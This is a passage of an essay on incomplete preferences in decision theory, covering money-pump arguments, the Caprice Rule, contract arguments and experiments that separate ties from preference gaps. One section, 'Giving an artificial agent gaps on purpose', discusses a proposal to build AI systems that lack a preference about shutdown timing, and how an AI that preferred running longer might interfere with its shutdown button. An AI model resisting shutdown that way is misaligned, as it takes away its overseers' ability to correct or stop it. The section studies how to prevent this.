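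Which axiom this agent violates depends on what we mean by a preference. Its preferences are incomplete if they are its judgments about what is better for it, but complete and intransitive if they are whatever its choices reveal. Atticus ranks B plus $1 above B, keeps A when offered B plus $1, and keeps B when offered A. If we read the last two choices as preferences, they put A above B plus $1 and B above A, which completes a cycle. The cycle does Atticus no harm because it is only in the choices, not in the judgments behind them.

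Mandler uses this to explain several patterns that behavioral economists have treated as mistakes, such as the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up a thing than they would have paid to get it. On this account, a single set of judgments explains all of a person's choices over time. Mandler argues that behavioral economists who posit a new preference at every decision risk a theory that no evidence could refute. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield (2013) also recommends keeping the status quo as a rule of thumb for choosing between goods that have no common measure of value.

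To use the rule, the agent needs to know only what it has now. But "not worse off" means not worse off than at the start, and applying the rule to one offer at a time still costs Atticus the vendor's $2. An agent without a status quo, such as a graduate with two job offers and no job, can't use the rule.

### Remembering what one has given up

An agent that plans ahead can get the extra $2 as well. In the online debate about these arguments, defenders of gaps proposed the Caprice Rule. The agent rules out any series of trades if it ranks the result below that of another available series, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest. This amounts to two restrictions on what it may end up with:

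- nothing worse than an option it has already turned down;
- nothing worse than an option it could still get.

The first restriction blocks the two-trade pump, because Atticus won't accept A once it has given up A plus $1 for B. The second restriction stops it from settling for A when it can see a way to get A plus $2, so it makes at least the first of the trades that lead there. It may still stop at B plus $1, which it doesn't rank against A plus $2. With the four offers, it ends up with either A plus $2 or B plus $1. If it refuses the third offer, it can't take B at the fourth, because it has just turned down B plus $1.

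The Caprice Rule never makes an agent act against its ranking, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what choices it will face. Suppose Atticus turned down X earlier and now has to choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires Z. This would go against Atticus's ranking only if Z were worse than Y, in which case Z would also be worse than X. Turning down X could then only have led to something worse, so with foresight Atticus would have chosen X.

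An agent that follows the rule still doesn't behave as if it had a single utility function. It may swap A for B, swap back, and then refuse to swap A for B plus $1. An agent with complete preferences that made the first two swaps would have to regard A and B as tied, so it would accept the third.

The rule requires Atticus to remember the A plus $1 it gave up for as long as someone might offer it A. Such memories can settle a choice that a gap in the ranking leaves open, though using them looks like the mistake of caring about sunk costs. An agent that looks ahead and has a complete ranking doesn't need them, because its ranking already determines what to do at each step. *Choices without preferences* (2025), published in *Psychological Review*, gives a similar analysis and argues that a theory of rational choice with incomplete preferences can help explain both the sunk cost effect and people's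 attachment to the status quo.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an essay written for a 2023 research program on AI safety, proves more general results. It starts from a rule in Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, under which an agent eliminates every option it ranks below another, and then any option tied with one it has eliminated. The essay's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to plans and adds that when several plans are still acceptable, the agent may choose only one that wasn't dominated at an earlier point.

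An agent that knows every choice it will face never ends up with a dominated result, whether it works backward, sticks to its first plan, or starts on the plan it likes most and reconsiders at every step. This also holds when events are uncertain, though for the agent that reconsiders at every step, the proof assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. The proof for an agent that works backward doesn't need this assumption, but the agent does need the memory, because Bradley's rule alone doesn't always prevent a dominated result.

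The results hold even without transitivity, as long as no cycle of "at least as good as" judgments contains a strict preference, a condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. They show that an agent can have gaps, look ahead and never follow a dominated plan. They don't refute Gustafsson's argument, because the rule lets past options affect present choices, which the third premise forbids.

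The three approaches make very different demands on the agent:

| Approach | What it must remember | What it must foresee | Avoids a sure loss | Avoids dominated plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo rule, one offer at a time | What it holds | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Gustafsson's precaution | Nothing | Later offers | No | No |
| Caprice Rule or Dynamic Strong Maximality | What it could have had | Later offers and their chances | Yes | Yes |

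### When the offers are uncertain

Critics of the Caprice Rule object that real agents rarely know which trades will be available. Defenders of the rule reply that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. Suppose Atticus can swap A for B, and there is a 50% chance that the vendor will then offer A plus $1 for B. If Atticus swaps and plans to accept the second offer, it has an even chance of ending up with A plus $1 or with B. The member of its committee who values A at $10 and B at nothing prefers to keep A, since the lottery is worth only $5.50 to them. The other member prefers the lottery. Atticus therefore doesn't rank keeping A and the lottery, and neither choice is dominated.

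Someone might still insist that Atticus should swap. If the second offer comes, Atticus gets A plus $1, which is better than A. If it doesn't, Atticus gets B, which is no worse than A. But an agent can't safely follow the principle behind this advice, which is to prefer a gamble that might turn out better and can't turn out worse. Consider four options that depend on a coin toss:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
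|---|---|---|
| 1 | B + $1 | B + $1 |
| 2 | B | A + $2 |
| 3 | A + $1 | A + $1 |
| 4 | A | B + $2 |

Option 1 is better than option 2 if the coin lands heads, and Atticus can't rank them if it lands tails. By the principle, Atticus therefore prefers option 1 to option 2. For the same reason, it prefers option 2 to option 3, option 3 to option 4, and option 4 to option 1. These strict preferences form a cycle, so a vendor can charge Atticus for trading around it.

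### The contract argument

*Why Not Subagents?* makes a different argument against gaps, using the example of John and David sharing a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. The paper argues that they should sign a contract to give up these vetoes, at least some of the time.

The essay gives John utilities of 2 for mushroom, 3 for pepperoni and 1 for anchovy, and David utilities of 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy. Suppose they expect mushroom on 80 of the next 100 evenings, with an offer to swap it for anchovy, and anchovy on the other 20, with an offer to swap it for pepperoni.

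| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 80 | 20 | 0 | 180 | 140 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 80 | 20 | 140 | 280 |
| David gives up his, and John has a 1/4 chance of giving up his | 60 | 20 | 20 | 200 | 160 |

John would refuse the second agreement because it means too much anchovy. The third solves this with a lottery. When they sign, they draw a random number that gives John a one-in-four chance of losing his veto. On average they have anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom on 20 evenings, and both of them gain. (The last row gives averages over the lottery.)

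The essay claims that an agent can make this kind of improvement whenever it ranks one option above another and can't rank a third against either. Such an agent has an incentive to fill its gaps, and it will keep doing so until its preferences fit a utility function. The essay leaves some difficulties open. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, they may not find odds that suit them both, although they could then bet with each other. If they learn more about the offers later, a fixed contract may no longer suit them.

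John and David are inconsistent because they look ahead when they sign the contract, but without one they judge each trade as if it were the last. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges this inconsistency and suggests that a designer or evolution might fix the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead.

Defenders of gaps say that the argument depends entirely on this shortsighted use of the veto. If John and David knew that they could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni on the same evening, the Caprice Rule would already stop them from settling for mushroom, so they would end up with either anchovy or pepperoni. If they didn't know, they would miss the pepperoni, but only as someone misses out by not buying what turns out to be the winning lottery ticket. They would never find out what they had missed, so they would have no reason to change their preferences.

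This reply leaves out the fact that John and David know roughly how often each offer will come over the 100 evenings. Vetoing everything is worse for both of them than the third agreement, so if they apply the Caprice Rule to the 100 evenings as a whole, they have to adopt that agreement or something else at least as good for one of them. They don't need new preferences for this, but they have to choose a policy in advance and stick to it.

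Defenders also point out that settling on a preference doesn't always help an agent that can't look ahead. Suppose it has to pick A or B. Half of all vendors will then offer A plus $1 to anyone who picked B, and the other half will offer B plus $1 to anyone who picked A. If the agent can't tell the vendors apart, it has a 50% chance of ending up with less than it could have had, whichever it picks. If 60% of vendors offer A plus $1, always picking B lowers that chance to 40%, and no other way of picking lowers it further.

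However, a different commitment does help, which is to accept every sweetened offer. Suppose the agent picks A or B at random and accepts half of the sweetened offers it then receives, so that it collects a dollar a quarter of the time. If it accepted all of them, it would collect a dollar half of the time and still end up with A as often as with B, so both members of Atticus's committee would vote for this commitment.

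### Taking the sugar

Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) discusses a simpler version of this problem. A coin toss has determined which of two closed boxes contains A and which contains B. Someone puts a dollar on the right-hand box. Should a person who can't rank A against B take that box?

It seems obvious that the person should prefer the box with the dollar, since both boxes offer the same chances of A and B. The argument against this is that they know they would have no such preference if they looked inside, whether the choice turned out to be between A and B plus $1 or between B and A plus $1. It is then unclear why they should have one before looking.

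Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* discusses two principles that conflict here. Under Stochastic Dominance, a rational agent must prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes, so the person must take the dollar. Under Statewise Maximality, an agent need not rank one gamble below another if the first is certain not to give a worse outcome, so the person may leave the dollar.

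If the person is like Atticus's committee, expected utility favors the box with the dollar. Each member values one item at $10 and the other at nothing, so the plain box is worth $5 to each of them and the box with the dollar is worth $6. Suppose Atticus holds the plain box and can swap it for the other. If it looks inside the boxes first, one member will veto the swap, so each member's expected value falls from $6 to $5. Both members would therefore pay almost a dollar to avoid looking, even though the information is free and Atticus has definite probabilities.

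In another version, the members make an agreement behind a "veil of ignorance", before they learn which item Atticus will hold. Suppose Atticus is equally likely to hold A or B, and a vendor will offer the other item plus $1. Both members gain a dollar by agreeing to swap either way. Once they learn that Atticus holds A, the member who prefers A will want to break the agreement. If Atticus had a 70% chance of holding A, that member wouldn't agree to swap every time. But both would accept the lottery from John and David's contract, in which Atticus always swaps when it holds B and swaps three times in seven when it holds A. Atticus would still end up with A 70% of the time, and would gain 60 cents on average.

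The sugar is the best evidence that gaps can be costly even to an agent that never follows a dominated plan on any single occasion. Suppose Atticus holds A on 500 days and B on 500 others, and gets the vendor's offer every day. It ends up with 500 of each whether it refuses every offer or accepts every offer, but accepting also earns it $1,000. Philosophers still disagree about whether such cases show that rational preferences must be complete. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, raises that question about another puzzle, in which an agent cares about several aspects of an outcome, and develops a new theory of choice under uncertainty for such agents.

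### Whether a gap has a correct completion

Whether an agent has a reason to complete its preferences, and what that reason is, depends on why it doesn't rank A against B. If it is indifferent, its preferences between them are already complete. If it knows too little about A and B, it can rank them on its best guess, and if it has too little evidence even to guess, it may find better evidence.

If an agent hasn't finished working out its ranking, there is a correct way to complete it. If a little more thought would show that B is worth 12 and A only 8, an agent that filled the gap with a coin toss would choose A half the time and lose 2 on average. It does better to leave the gap open while it calculates, and to apply the Caprice Rule to the comparisons it has already worked out, such as that A plus $2 is better than A.

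Gustafsson wouldn't say an agent has a gap just because it hasn't yet compared two options. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. A pocket calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it has a method for finding any sum. Completeness likewise requires only that an agent have a method for ranking any two options, which is a much more reasonable demand than having already ranked them all. But an agent that has to trade before its method gives an answer still needs a rule for doing so.

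An agent can settle some hard choices by finding the right comparison. Mandler's *Introduction* considers someone with two job offers, one with a higher salary and a longer commute. If that job pays $1,000 more a year for 250 more hours of driving, the extra driving earns $4 an hour, and most people could then decide. But even after more thought, they might not be able to say exactly what hourly rate would change their minds. Mandler holds that even a well-informed person with clear options may have "no bedrock of true preference" to discover. On this view, economists should stop asking whether people's attachment to the status quo will fade with reflection, since a rational person may have no reason to give it up.

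If there is no such bedrock, no completion is the correct one. Someone who values a friendship and a career but has no common measure for them would neither correct an error nor make one by adopting an exchange rate. A completion never reverses a ranking they already have, so it wouldn't lead them to choose anything they now consider worse. The lack of a right answer is a reason not to search for one, but the person can still pick an exchange rate.

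Critics of gaps argue that for any capable agent with gaps, one could build an equally capable agent without them, and that it would often be simpler. This agent would not need to keep track of what it had turned down, because a complete ranking and some foresight are enough to avoid dominated plans. The critics also say that an agent with gaps will always miss out on some gains.

The sugar example shows that they are right about an agent that makes the same kind of choice many times and judges each one separately. But an agent with gaps can collect that money by adopting a policy, as Atticus's members did behind the veil. The argument from repeated choices also has little force for someone who will choose between law and music only once. They won't have other such choices to make up for what they give up in this one, and whichever career they choose, they won't have passed up one they rank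 higher.

### Giving an artificial agent gaps on purpose

In 2023 Elliott Thornley proposed using gaps to build AI systems that let people shut them down. He suggested training a system to rank outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but to have no preference between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time. This lack of preference has to be a gap rather than indifference. If the system considered shutdown today and shutdown next week equally good, any small advantage of the later date would make it prefer to wait, and it might then interfere with the shutdown button. With a gap, the system can still have no preference when the later date has a small advantage.

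The contract argument threatens this plan, because it implies that such a system would tend to fill its gaps. *Why Not Subagents?* draws this conclusion. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that a system can keep its gaps without following dominated plans, and considers whether the system's own past choices would gradually fill the gaps. It concludes that no gaps fill if no new options appear. If options appear that the system hadn't thought of, a limited number may fill.

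The essay compares the system to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict its destination, but only because it has already chosen arbitrarily. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this "frontloads" the problem, because the system effectively settles its preferences at the start. The two descriptions predict the same behavior for a single plan, but they differ about what the system would do if it started again, since a mule with a real gap might walk the other way.

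Even if an agent's own choices don't fill a gap in its preferences, the agent has little reason to preserve the gap. An agent that prefers X to Y will usually resist a change that would make it prefer Y, because it would then choose something it now considers worse. An agent that doesn't rank X against Y has no such reason to resist acquiring a preference for either one.

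## Telling the explanations apart by experiment

A single choice can't show whether someone is indifferent between the options or hasn't ranked them, so experimenters have to collect other evidence. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let people tick as many items on a menu as they liked. Other economists have changed the menu, charged people for putting off a choice, or asked the same question several times to see whether the answer varied.

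### Patterns across menus

A person might be happy with either A or B because they tie, or because the person doesn't rank them and adding a dollar to A wouldn't change that. Suppose the person is offered A, B and A+, which is A with a dollar added, and will take any option that no other option on the menu beats. If A and B tie, the person will take only A+. If the person doesn't rank B against either A or A+, they will take either A+ or B.

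| Menu | If A and B tie | If there is a gap |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A or B | A or B |
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |
| A, A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |

The economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed a test of this kind in 2006. They look for a reversal, in which a person accepts B and rejects A from one menu, but accepts A from another menu that also contains B. A person with a gap between A and B does this, rejecting A only when the menu includes A+, which they prefer to A but not to B. Indifference between A and B can't produce this reversal, because any option the person prefers to one they also prefer to the other.

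Two choices can be enough to show that someone's preferences are incomplete. This happens if they choose A when offered A and B, but choose B when also offered A+, an improved version of A. If their preferences were complete, they would prefer A+ to B as well as to A.

The lack of a reversal doesn't prove that two options tie. The person with a gap accepts both A+ and B from every menu that contains the two, yet doesn't rank them. By Mandler's criterion, tied options must beat exactly the same things. A+ and B fail this test because the person stops accepting A when A+ is added to the menu, but not when B is added.

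Gerasimou points out a more basic limit. If a person is willing to choose any option that no other option beats, we can replace all of that person's ties with gaps without changing a single choice. So choices from menus can't prove that two tins of soup are tied, though they can reveal gaps.

Letting people defer a choice can help distinguish indifference from an inability to rank the options. Gerasimou's 2018 criterion assumes that people choose only when some option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise wait. Offered A and B, someone who is indifferent takes either, while someone who can't rank them waits. If A+, an improved version of A, is added to the menu, the first person takes A+ and the second still waits. Neither waits when offered just A and A+. People can have other reasons to wait, so the criterion is reliable only where its assumption holds.

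Random choice provides a third kind of evidence. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) describes a 2022 theory by Ok and Tserenjigmid as assuming a connection between randomness in people's choices and incompleteness in their preferences. Suppose A and B are different pizzas, and A+ is A plus a dollar. When asked repeatedly, someone varies in their choice between A and B, and between A+ and B, but always takes A+ over A. A gap in their preferences can explain this pattern, but ties can't. Noise can explain it too, because a person who values all three options about equally could easily misjudge one pizza against another but would be unlikely to overlook a dollar added to the same pizza.

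### Paying to put off a choice

In 2006, Danan and Ziegelmeyer let people choose between lotteries and sums of money, or pay a small amount to postpone the choice for a week. The sums for which someone will pay to wait form a range, and the width of that range measures the gap in their preferences, much as in Karni and Vierø's definition.

Paying the fee rules out an exact tie, since an indifferent person gains nothing by waiting, but it rules out little else. In a week people can look things up or think the choice through, and Atticus was willing to pay to learn what B was worth even when its preferences were complete. Halevy and colleagues add that people may simply like to keep their options open, or expect their tastes to change.

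Costa-Gomes, Cueva, Gerasimou and Tejiščák (2022) made one group choose from every menu and let another pay a small fee to defer. The choices of the group that had to choose were less consistent. Luce and Raiffa had predicted something like this in 1957, writing that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives" (quoted in Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025, *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*).

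Gaps in people's preferences would explain why they choose more consistently when they can defer, because they needn't invent an answer where they have none. But a person with complete preferences who sometimes makes mistakes would also become more consistent by skipping the hardest menus. The comparison is evidence against indifference as the only explanation, since indifferent people have no reason to pay the fee for deferring, but it doesn't distinguish gaps from mistakes or from the effort of thinking.

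### Choosing between gift cards

In Gerasimou's experiment, people could tick several items on a menu, and some could also defer the choice. The six options were pairs of £10 gift cards for shops, cafés and restaurants in St Andrews. Each person saw 50 menus, covering every possible set of two (15 menus), three (20) or four (15) options. One group had to tick at least one item on every menu. The other could instead answer "I'm not choosing now".

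At the end, the computer drew one menu to determine each person's reward. People who had ticked some but not all of its items chose again from the menu. They received the item they chose, plus £2.40 if they had ticked it earlier or £1.20 if they had not. People who had deferred chose an item at this point and received £2.10, so deferring cost them 30p. People who had ticked every item received one of them at random and £2.40.

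In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) concludes that complete preferences best explain the choices of about 33% of participants, and incomplete preferences those of about 22%. The breakdown below excludes nine people who always deferred or always ticked everything.

| Best explanation | Had to choose (138 people) | Could defer (135 people) | Everyone |
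|---|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences | 61 | 30 | 91 (33%) |
| Gaps, taking anything unbeaten | 16 | 7 | 23 (8%) |
| Gaps, waiting unless one option is best | – | 37 | 37 (14%) |
| None of these | 61 | 61 | 122 (45%) |

A model counted as explaining a person's choices if its predictions were wrong on at most five of the 50, with a half-right answer counting as part of a mistake. Random choices are unlikely to fit a model this closely. Among 10,000 simulated people who ticked items at random, the closest was still more than 13 choices away from every model.

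In the 2022 draft, Gerasimou reported that 100 of the 138 people who had to choose, or 72%, came close to having complete preferences. The later figure for the same people is 44%. The earlier figure was higher because the analysis allowed up to 15 deviations and didn't compare complete preferences with incomplete ones. The overall shares have been stable since a December 2024 draft.

The groups also differed greatly, which the overall shares don't show. Among people who could defer, gaps explained 44 and complete preferences only 30. This is partly due to the scoring, because a person with complete preferences should never defer. Anyone who deferred six times was therefore too far from that model to count as fitting it, whether they deferred because of a gap or out of boredom.

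Boredom doesn't fit the pattern of deferrals very well, though. People deferred 12% of the choices between two items, 7% of those between three and 4% of those between four. They also took longer to defer when the menu was longer, averaging about 6, 10 and 13 seconds, so they were apparently reading it. Being overwhelmed by long menus doesn't explain the pattern either, because it would have made people defer more often as the menus grew.

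About four in five of the people whose choices one of the models explained had at least one tie in their ranking, and 30 of the 37 who waited unless one option was best had both ties and gaps. This doesn't contradict Mandler's argument that ties are rare, because that argument concerned goods that come in any quantity. However, some of the apparent ties may not be real.

People who had to choose ticked both items in 16% of menus of two and exactly two items in 47% of menus of three. If 16% of the 15 pairs tie, about 2.4 pairs are tied. Each pair appears in four of the 20 menus of three, so tied pairs appear about 9.7 times in all. Menus where people ticked all three items account for about 3.9 of those appearances. With the remaining 5.8, people could tick exactly two items in at most 5.8 of the 20 menus, or 29%, which is less than the observed 47%.

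The rewards suggest where the rest came from. Someone who ticked both items on a menu of two handed the decision to chance. Someone who ticked two items out of three could choose between them at the end for nothing. Ticking two was a free way to defer, and people who used it for that purpose look indifferent in the data. (It's also possible that people who were indifferent often ticked only one item in the menus of two, since they lost nothing by it.)

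The classification was also unstable. Gerasimou split each person's choices into a first and a second half. Of the 74 people in the deferral group whose choices a model explained, only 15 had the same best model in both halves and overall. Seventeen went from incomplete to complete preferences, and eight went the other way. Nobody had told them anything new about the gift cards, but they may have worked out what they wanted as they chose. However, 25 choices is not many for telling three models apart.

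### Choosing at random on purpose

People may answer the same question differently on different occasions because they made a mistake, forgot their first answer or were in a different mood. In 2017 Agranov and Ortoleva tested these explanations by asking some questions several times in a row, after telling people that the questions would be repeated. Many people still varied their answers.

Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the experiment with 49 students in California and recorded their mouse movements. The students first answered ten questions about pairs of lotteries, each four times, with other questions in between. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row. In the first part, 84% of the students varied their answer to at least one question, and in the second, 65% did.

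In the second part, 92 of the 99 cases of varied answers came from four hard questions in which neither lottery was obviously better, and no student varied their answers when one lottery was at least as good as the other whatever the die roll. Twelve students did so in the first part, so noise clearly played some role there.

Adamo and Coricelli used mouse movements to measure hesitation. Each student moved the cursor from the bottom of the screen toward one of two lotteries at the top, and the researchers measured the area between the cursor's path and a straight line. A large area suggests that the student was also drawn to the other lottery. When the same question came three times in a row, the area was large the first time and much smaller afterward, as if students had planned all three answers at the start. When the repetitions were far apart, the area stayed about the same.

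The area also predicted which answers would differ from the first one, while response times didn't predict this after the analysis allowed for difficulty. In the spaced-out part, however, the area's predictive power came entirely from the 12 students who had picked worse lotteries. The other 37 moved the mouse in much the same way whether or not they changed their answer. Adamo and Coricelli take this as a sign that these 37 were varying their answers on purpose rather than making errors.

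That is possible, but finding no difference among 37 people is weak evidence. Students who varied their answers to the hard questions in one part were not significantly more likely to do so in the other. Adamo and Coricelli fitted two very simple models to the choices, and expected utility with random errors did somewhat better than a model in which people toss a coin when two options are almost equally good. They consider that comparison inconclusive and say that three or four repetitions are too few to decide between more realistic models.

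Even if people do choose at random on purpose, they may do so because they are indifferent, because their preferences have a gap, or because they like to hedge. In one of the four spaced-out rounds, students could pay a token worth about five cents to let a coin decide, and those who paid were more likely to vary their answers elsewhere. This counts against indifference, because an indifferent person could toss their own coin instead of paying.

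Cettolin and Riedl (2019) used a different test for gaps in people's preferences. They had people choose between a lottery with known odds and a bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of colors. People could also ask for a random draw to decide between the two. As the known odds rise, someone with complete preferences and no taste for hedging should switch from the urn to the lottery and be indifferent at one point at most. Indifference therefore doesn't explain why someone would ask for the random draw over a range of odds.

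This person could still be hedging against the unknown urn. Cettolin and Riedl therefore also measured how much people would pay for the random draw. A hedger prefers the draw to either option and should pay something for it, so Cettolin and Riedl took a refusal to pay anything as evidence of a gap in the person's ranking. But a hedger who gained very little from the draw might not bother to pay either. Agranov and Ortoleva later had people value lotteries in a similar way. Many gave wide ranges, but Agranov and Ortoleva left open whether hedging or gaps were responsible.

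### Betting on the larger shape

Halevy and colleagues tried to separate ties, hedging and gaps in one experiment. They showed 218 students in Toronto twelve pictures of two shapes each and had them bet on which shape was larger to win 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone wants the prize, so a student who can't rank the two bets is unsure about the shapes rather than torn between conflicting tastes.

For each picture, the students answered three questions. The first compared a bet on the left shape with lotteries that had a known chance of winning the same prize, and the second did the same for a bet on the right shape. Students could name either a single chance at which they would switch from the bet to the lottery, or a range in which a coin toss would decide which of the two they got. In the third question, they bet on the left shape or the right one, or chose the odds for a random draw between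 the two bets.

A student with a definite probability gives a single number for each side, the two numbers add up to 100%, and the student has no reason to randomize unless both are 50%, which is a tie. Hedging is harder to exclude, because choosing left or right by coin toss gives a 50% chance of winning whichever shape is larger, and a student who dislikes unknown odds may value that.

Halevy and colleagues show that hedging has limits. Suppose a student gives a range of 45% to 55% for both bets, and so chooses, over a 55% lottery, a coin toss between that lottery and the left bet. The student does the same with the right bet. If the student's preferences are complete, each coin toss must be at least as good as the 55% lottery. For anyone who likes hedging, an even mixture of the two coin tosses must then be at least as good too. But this mixture gives the lottery half the time and each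 of the bets a quarter of the time. One of the bets always wins, so the chance of getting the prize is

½ × 55% + ¼ × 100% = 52.5%.

The student would have to consider a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as good as a 55% chance. A student with a gap in their preferences avoids this contradiction, because tossing a coin between two options they can't rank doesn't commit them to considering the toss as good as either.

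The students randomized between the two shapes in 63% of the rounds. Their answers fit a tie in 32% of those rounds, hedging in 38%, and neither in the remaining 30%. Halevy and colleagues attribute this last group to gaps. They treat 30% as a minimum because a person with a gap may happen to give answers that also fit hedging.

Halevy and colleagues also compared the answers with a version of Bewley's model in which people toss a coin when they can't rank two bets. If a student thinks the chance that the left shape is larger is between 40% and 70%, the chance for the right shape must be between 30% and 60%. The four limits average 50%, as they would for any range. The average was between 49% and 51% in about half of the rounds in which students gave at least one range. The standard models of hedging that they tested predict lower averages for wider ranges, and the answers rarely fit those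 models.

Confusion about the rules is an obvious alternative explanation. Halevy and colleagues report that 73% of the students at least once gave answers that ruled out hedging, as did 63% of those who did well on a quiz about the rules. But the students also lost little by giving a range to show that they weren't sure. The ranges averaged 27 percentage points, and naming the midpoint of such a range instead would have raised a student's chance of winning by less than one percentage point.

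One comparison is directly relevant to why people can't rank the bets. All students saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with nearly the same areas as the squares. They could compare the squares' areas by comparing one side of each, but for the rectangles they had to multiply, or at least weigh length against width.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
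| Gave 50% for both bets | 50% | 18% |
| Gave at least one range | 32% | 54% |
| Gave answers that rule out hedging | 19% | 28% |
| Median time to answer | 39 seconds | 48 seconds |

The students did about equally well on both pairs, but the rectangles were harder to think about. With the squares, many students treated a difference too small to see as a tie, though Luce's coffee drinker shows that such ties needn't be transitive. With the rectangles, more of them gave answers that look like gaps. Everything they needed was on the screen, so these gaps came from limited eyesight and unfinished arithmetic, and a student with a ruler could have closed them. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about people who know all they need to about two careers and still can't choose.

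### The same menus five times

Dohmen and Gerasimou kept the options fixed and observed how people chose as they became familiar with them. They showed 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn 15 menus of money lotteries, presenting each menu five times. Nobody saw a lottery's outcome or learned anything new about the lotteries until all 75 choices were over. People could pay 50 pence or 50 cents to put off a choice.

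In the first round, 34% of the participants made choices that fit a single ranking without ties. By the fifth, 57.5% did, and the average time per choice had fallen from 21 seconds to 8. The share who violated transitivity dropped from 25% to 12%. Participants who started inconsistent and became consistent scored higher on a test of reasoning than those who stayed inconsistent.

This is roughly what we would expect if people had all the facts from the start and needed time to work out what followed from them. But we would also expect it if their preferences had gaps. Someone who can't rank two lotteries may pick one arbitrarily, remember the choice and repeat it. Their later choices would then look complete even though they had worked out nothing new about the lotteries.

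The share of people who put off at least one choice hardly changed, from 16% in the first round to 15% in the last. Twenty-two people put off the same menu all five times. If they had deferred because they needed longer to think, seeing the menu four more times should have helped at least some of them decide.

Dohmen and Gerasimou included two lotteries that were both worth 12 on average. One gave a 30% chance of 10 and a 45% chance of 20, and the other a 40% chance of 9 and a 35% chance of 24. A second pair halved all these chances, which produced awkward figures such as 22.5%. By the independence axiom, halving the chances shouldn't affect how the lotteries compare, so a person who can't rank the first pair because of conflicting attitudes to risk should have the same difficulty with the second. A person who finds the arithmetic too hard should have more trouble with the second pair. People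 deferred mainly when no lottery was clearly better or when the lotteries were complicated, so both causes may have contributed.

The repetitions also allowed a test of ties. Dohmen and Gerasimou treated all the lotteries that a person ever chose from a given menu as tied for best, and checked whether the result fit one ranking. It did for 80 people (26%), 46 of whom needed at least one tie. The other 74% failed the test, so the method did not "make indifference all-pervasive", as Davidson and Marschak had warned in 1959 that it probably would.

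Even so, 65 of those 80 people also satisfied the conditions that Dohmen and Gerasimou tested for random utility, a theory in which a person's ranking is strict but fluctuates between occasions. So for most of the people whose varying answers look like ties, the choices alone don't rule out fluctuation. Dohmen and Gerasimou tried to divide the 65 by speed, reasoning that people with clear preferences decide faster. They classified 40 as more likely to have stable preferences and 25 as more likely to fluctuate, but the division is rough because they took their cutoff from the median of just 15 people.

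### Changing one thing at a time

None of these experiments gave one group more facts about a fixed set of options and another group more time to think about the same options. In Danan and Ziegelmeyer's experiment, subjects could have both learned more and thought more during the week. Dohmen and Gerasimou gave all their subjects more time, so they had no comparison group. The experiment with squares and rectangles comes closest, because the areas stayed almost the same while the work needed to compare them changed.

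Suppose a person prefers neither A to B nor B to A. A study could in principle tell all the explanations apart by separately varying the facts the person has and the time they have to decide, and by also testing the effect of slightly improving one option.

| Why the person has no preference | Would a dollar settle it? | Could more facts? | Could more time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options tie, and the person knows all about them | Yes | No | No |
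| The person's best guesses tie | Yes | Yes | No |
| The evidence is too thin for a best guess | No | Yes | No |
| The person hasn't finished working it out | No | No | Yes |
| The person has no common measure for the two | No | No | No |

An experimenter could start with the shapes, having some students judge the rectangles by eye, printing the side lengths for others, and printing the areas for the rest. The second group would have exact facts but would still need to multiply, while the third would have nothing left to work out. Testing the last row of the table would require options like the two careers, where nobody can print the answer. The best evidence for a gap that neither learning nor thinking can close would be people who still deferred after receiving every fact they asked for and as much time as they wanted, and who weren't swayed by a dollar.
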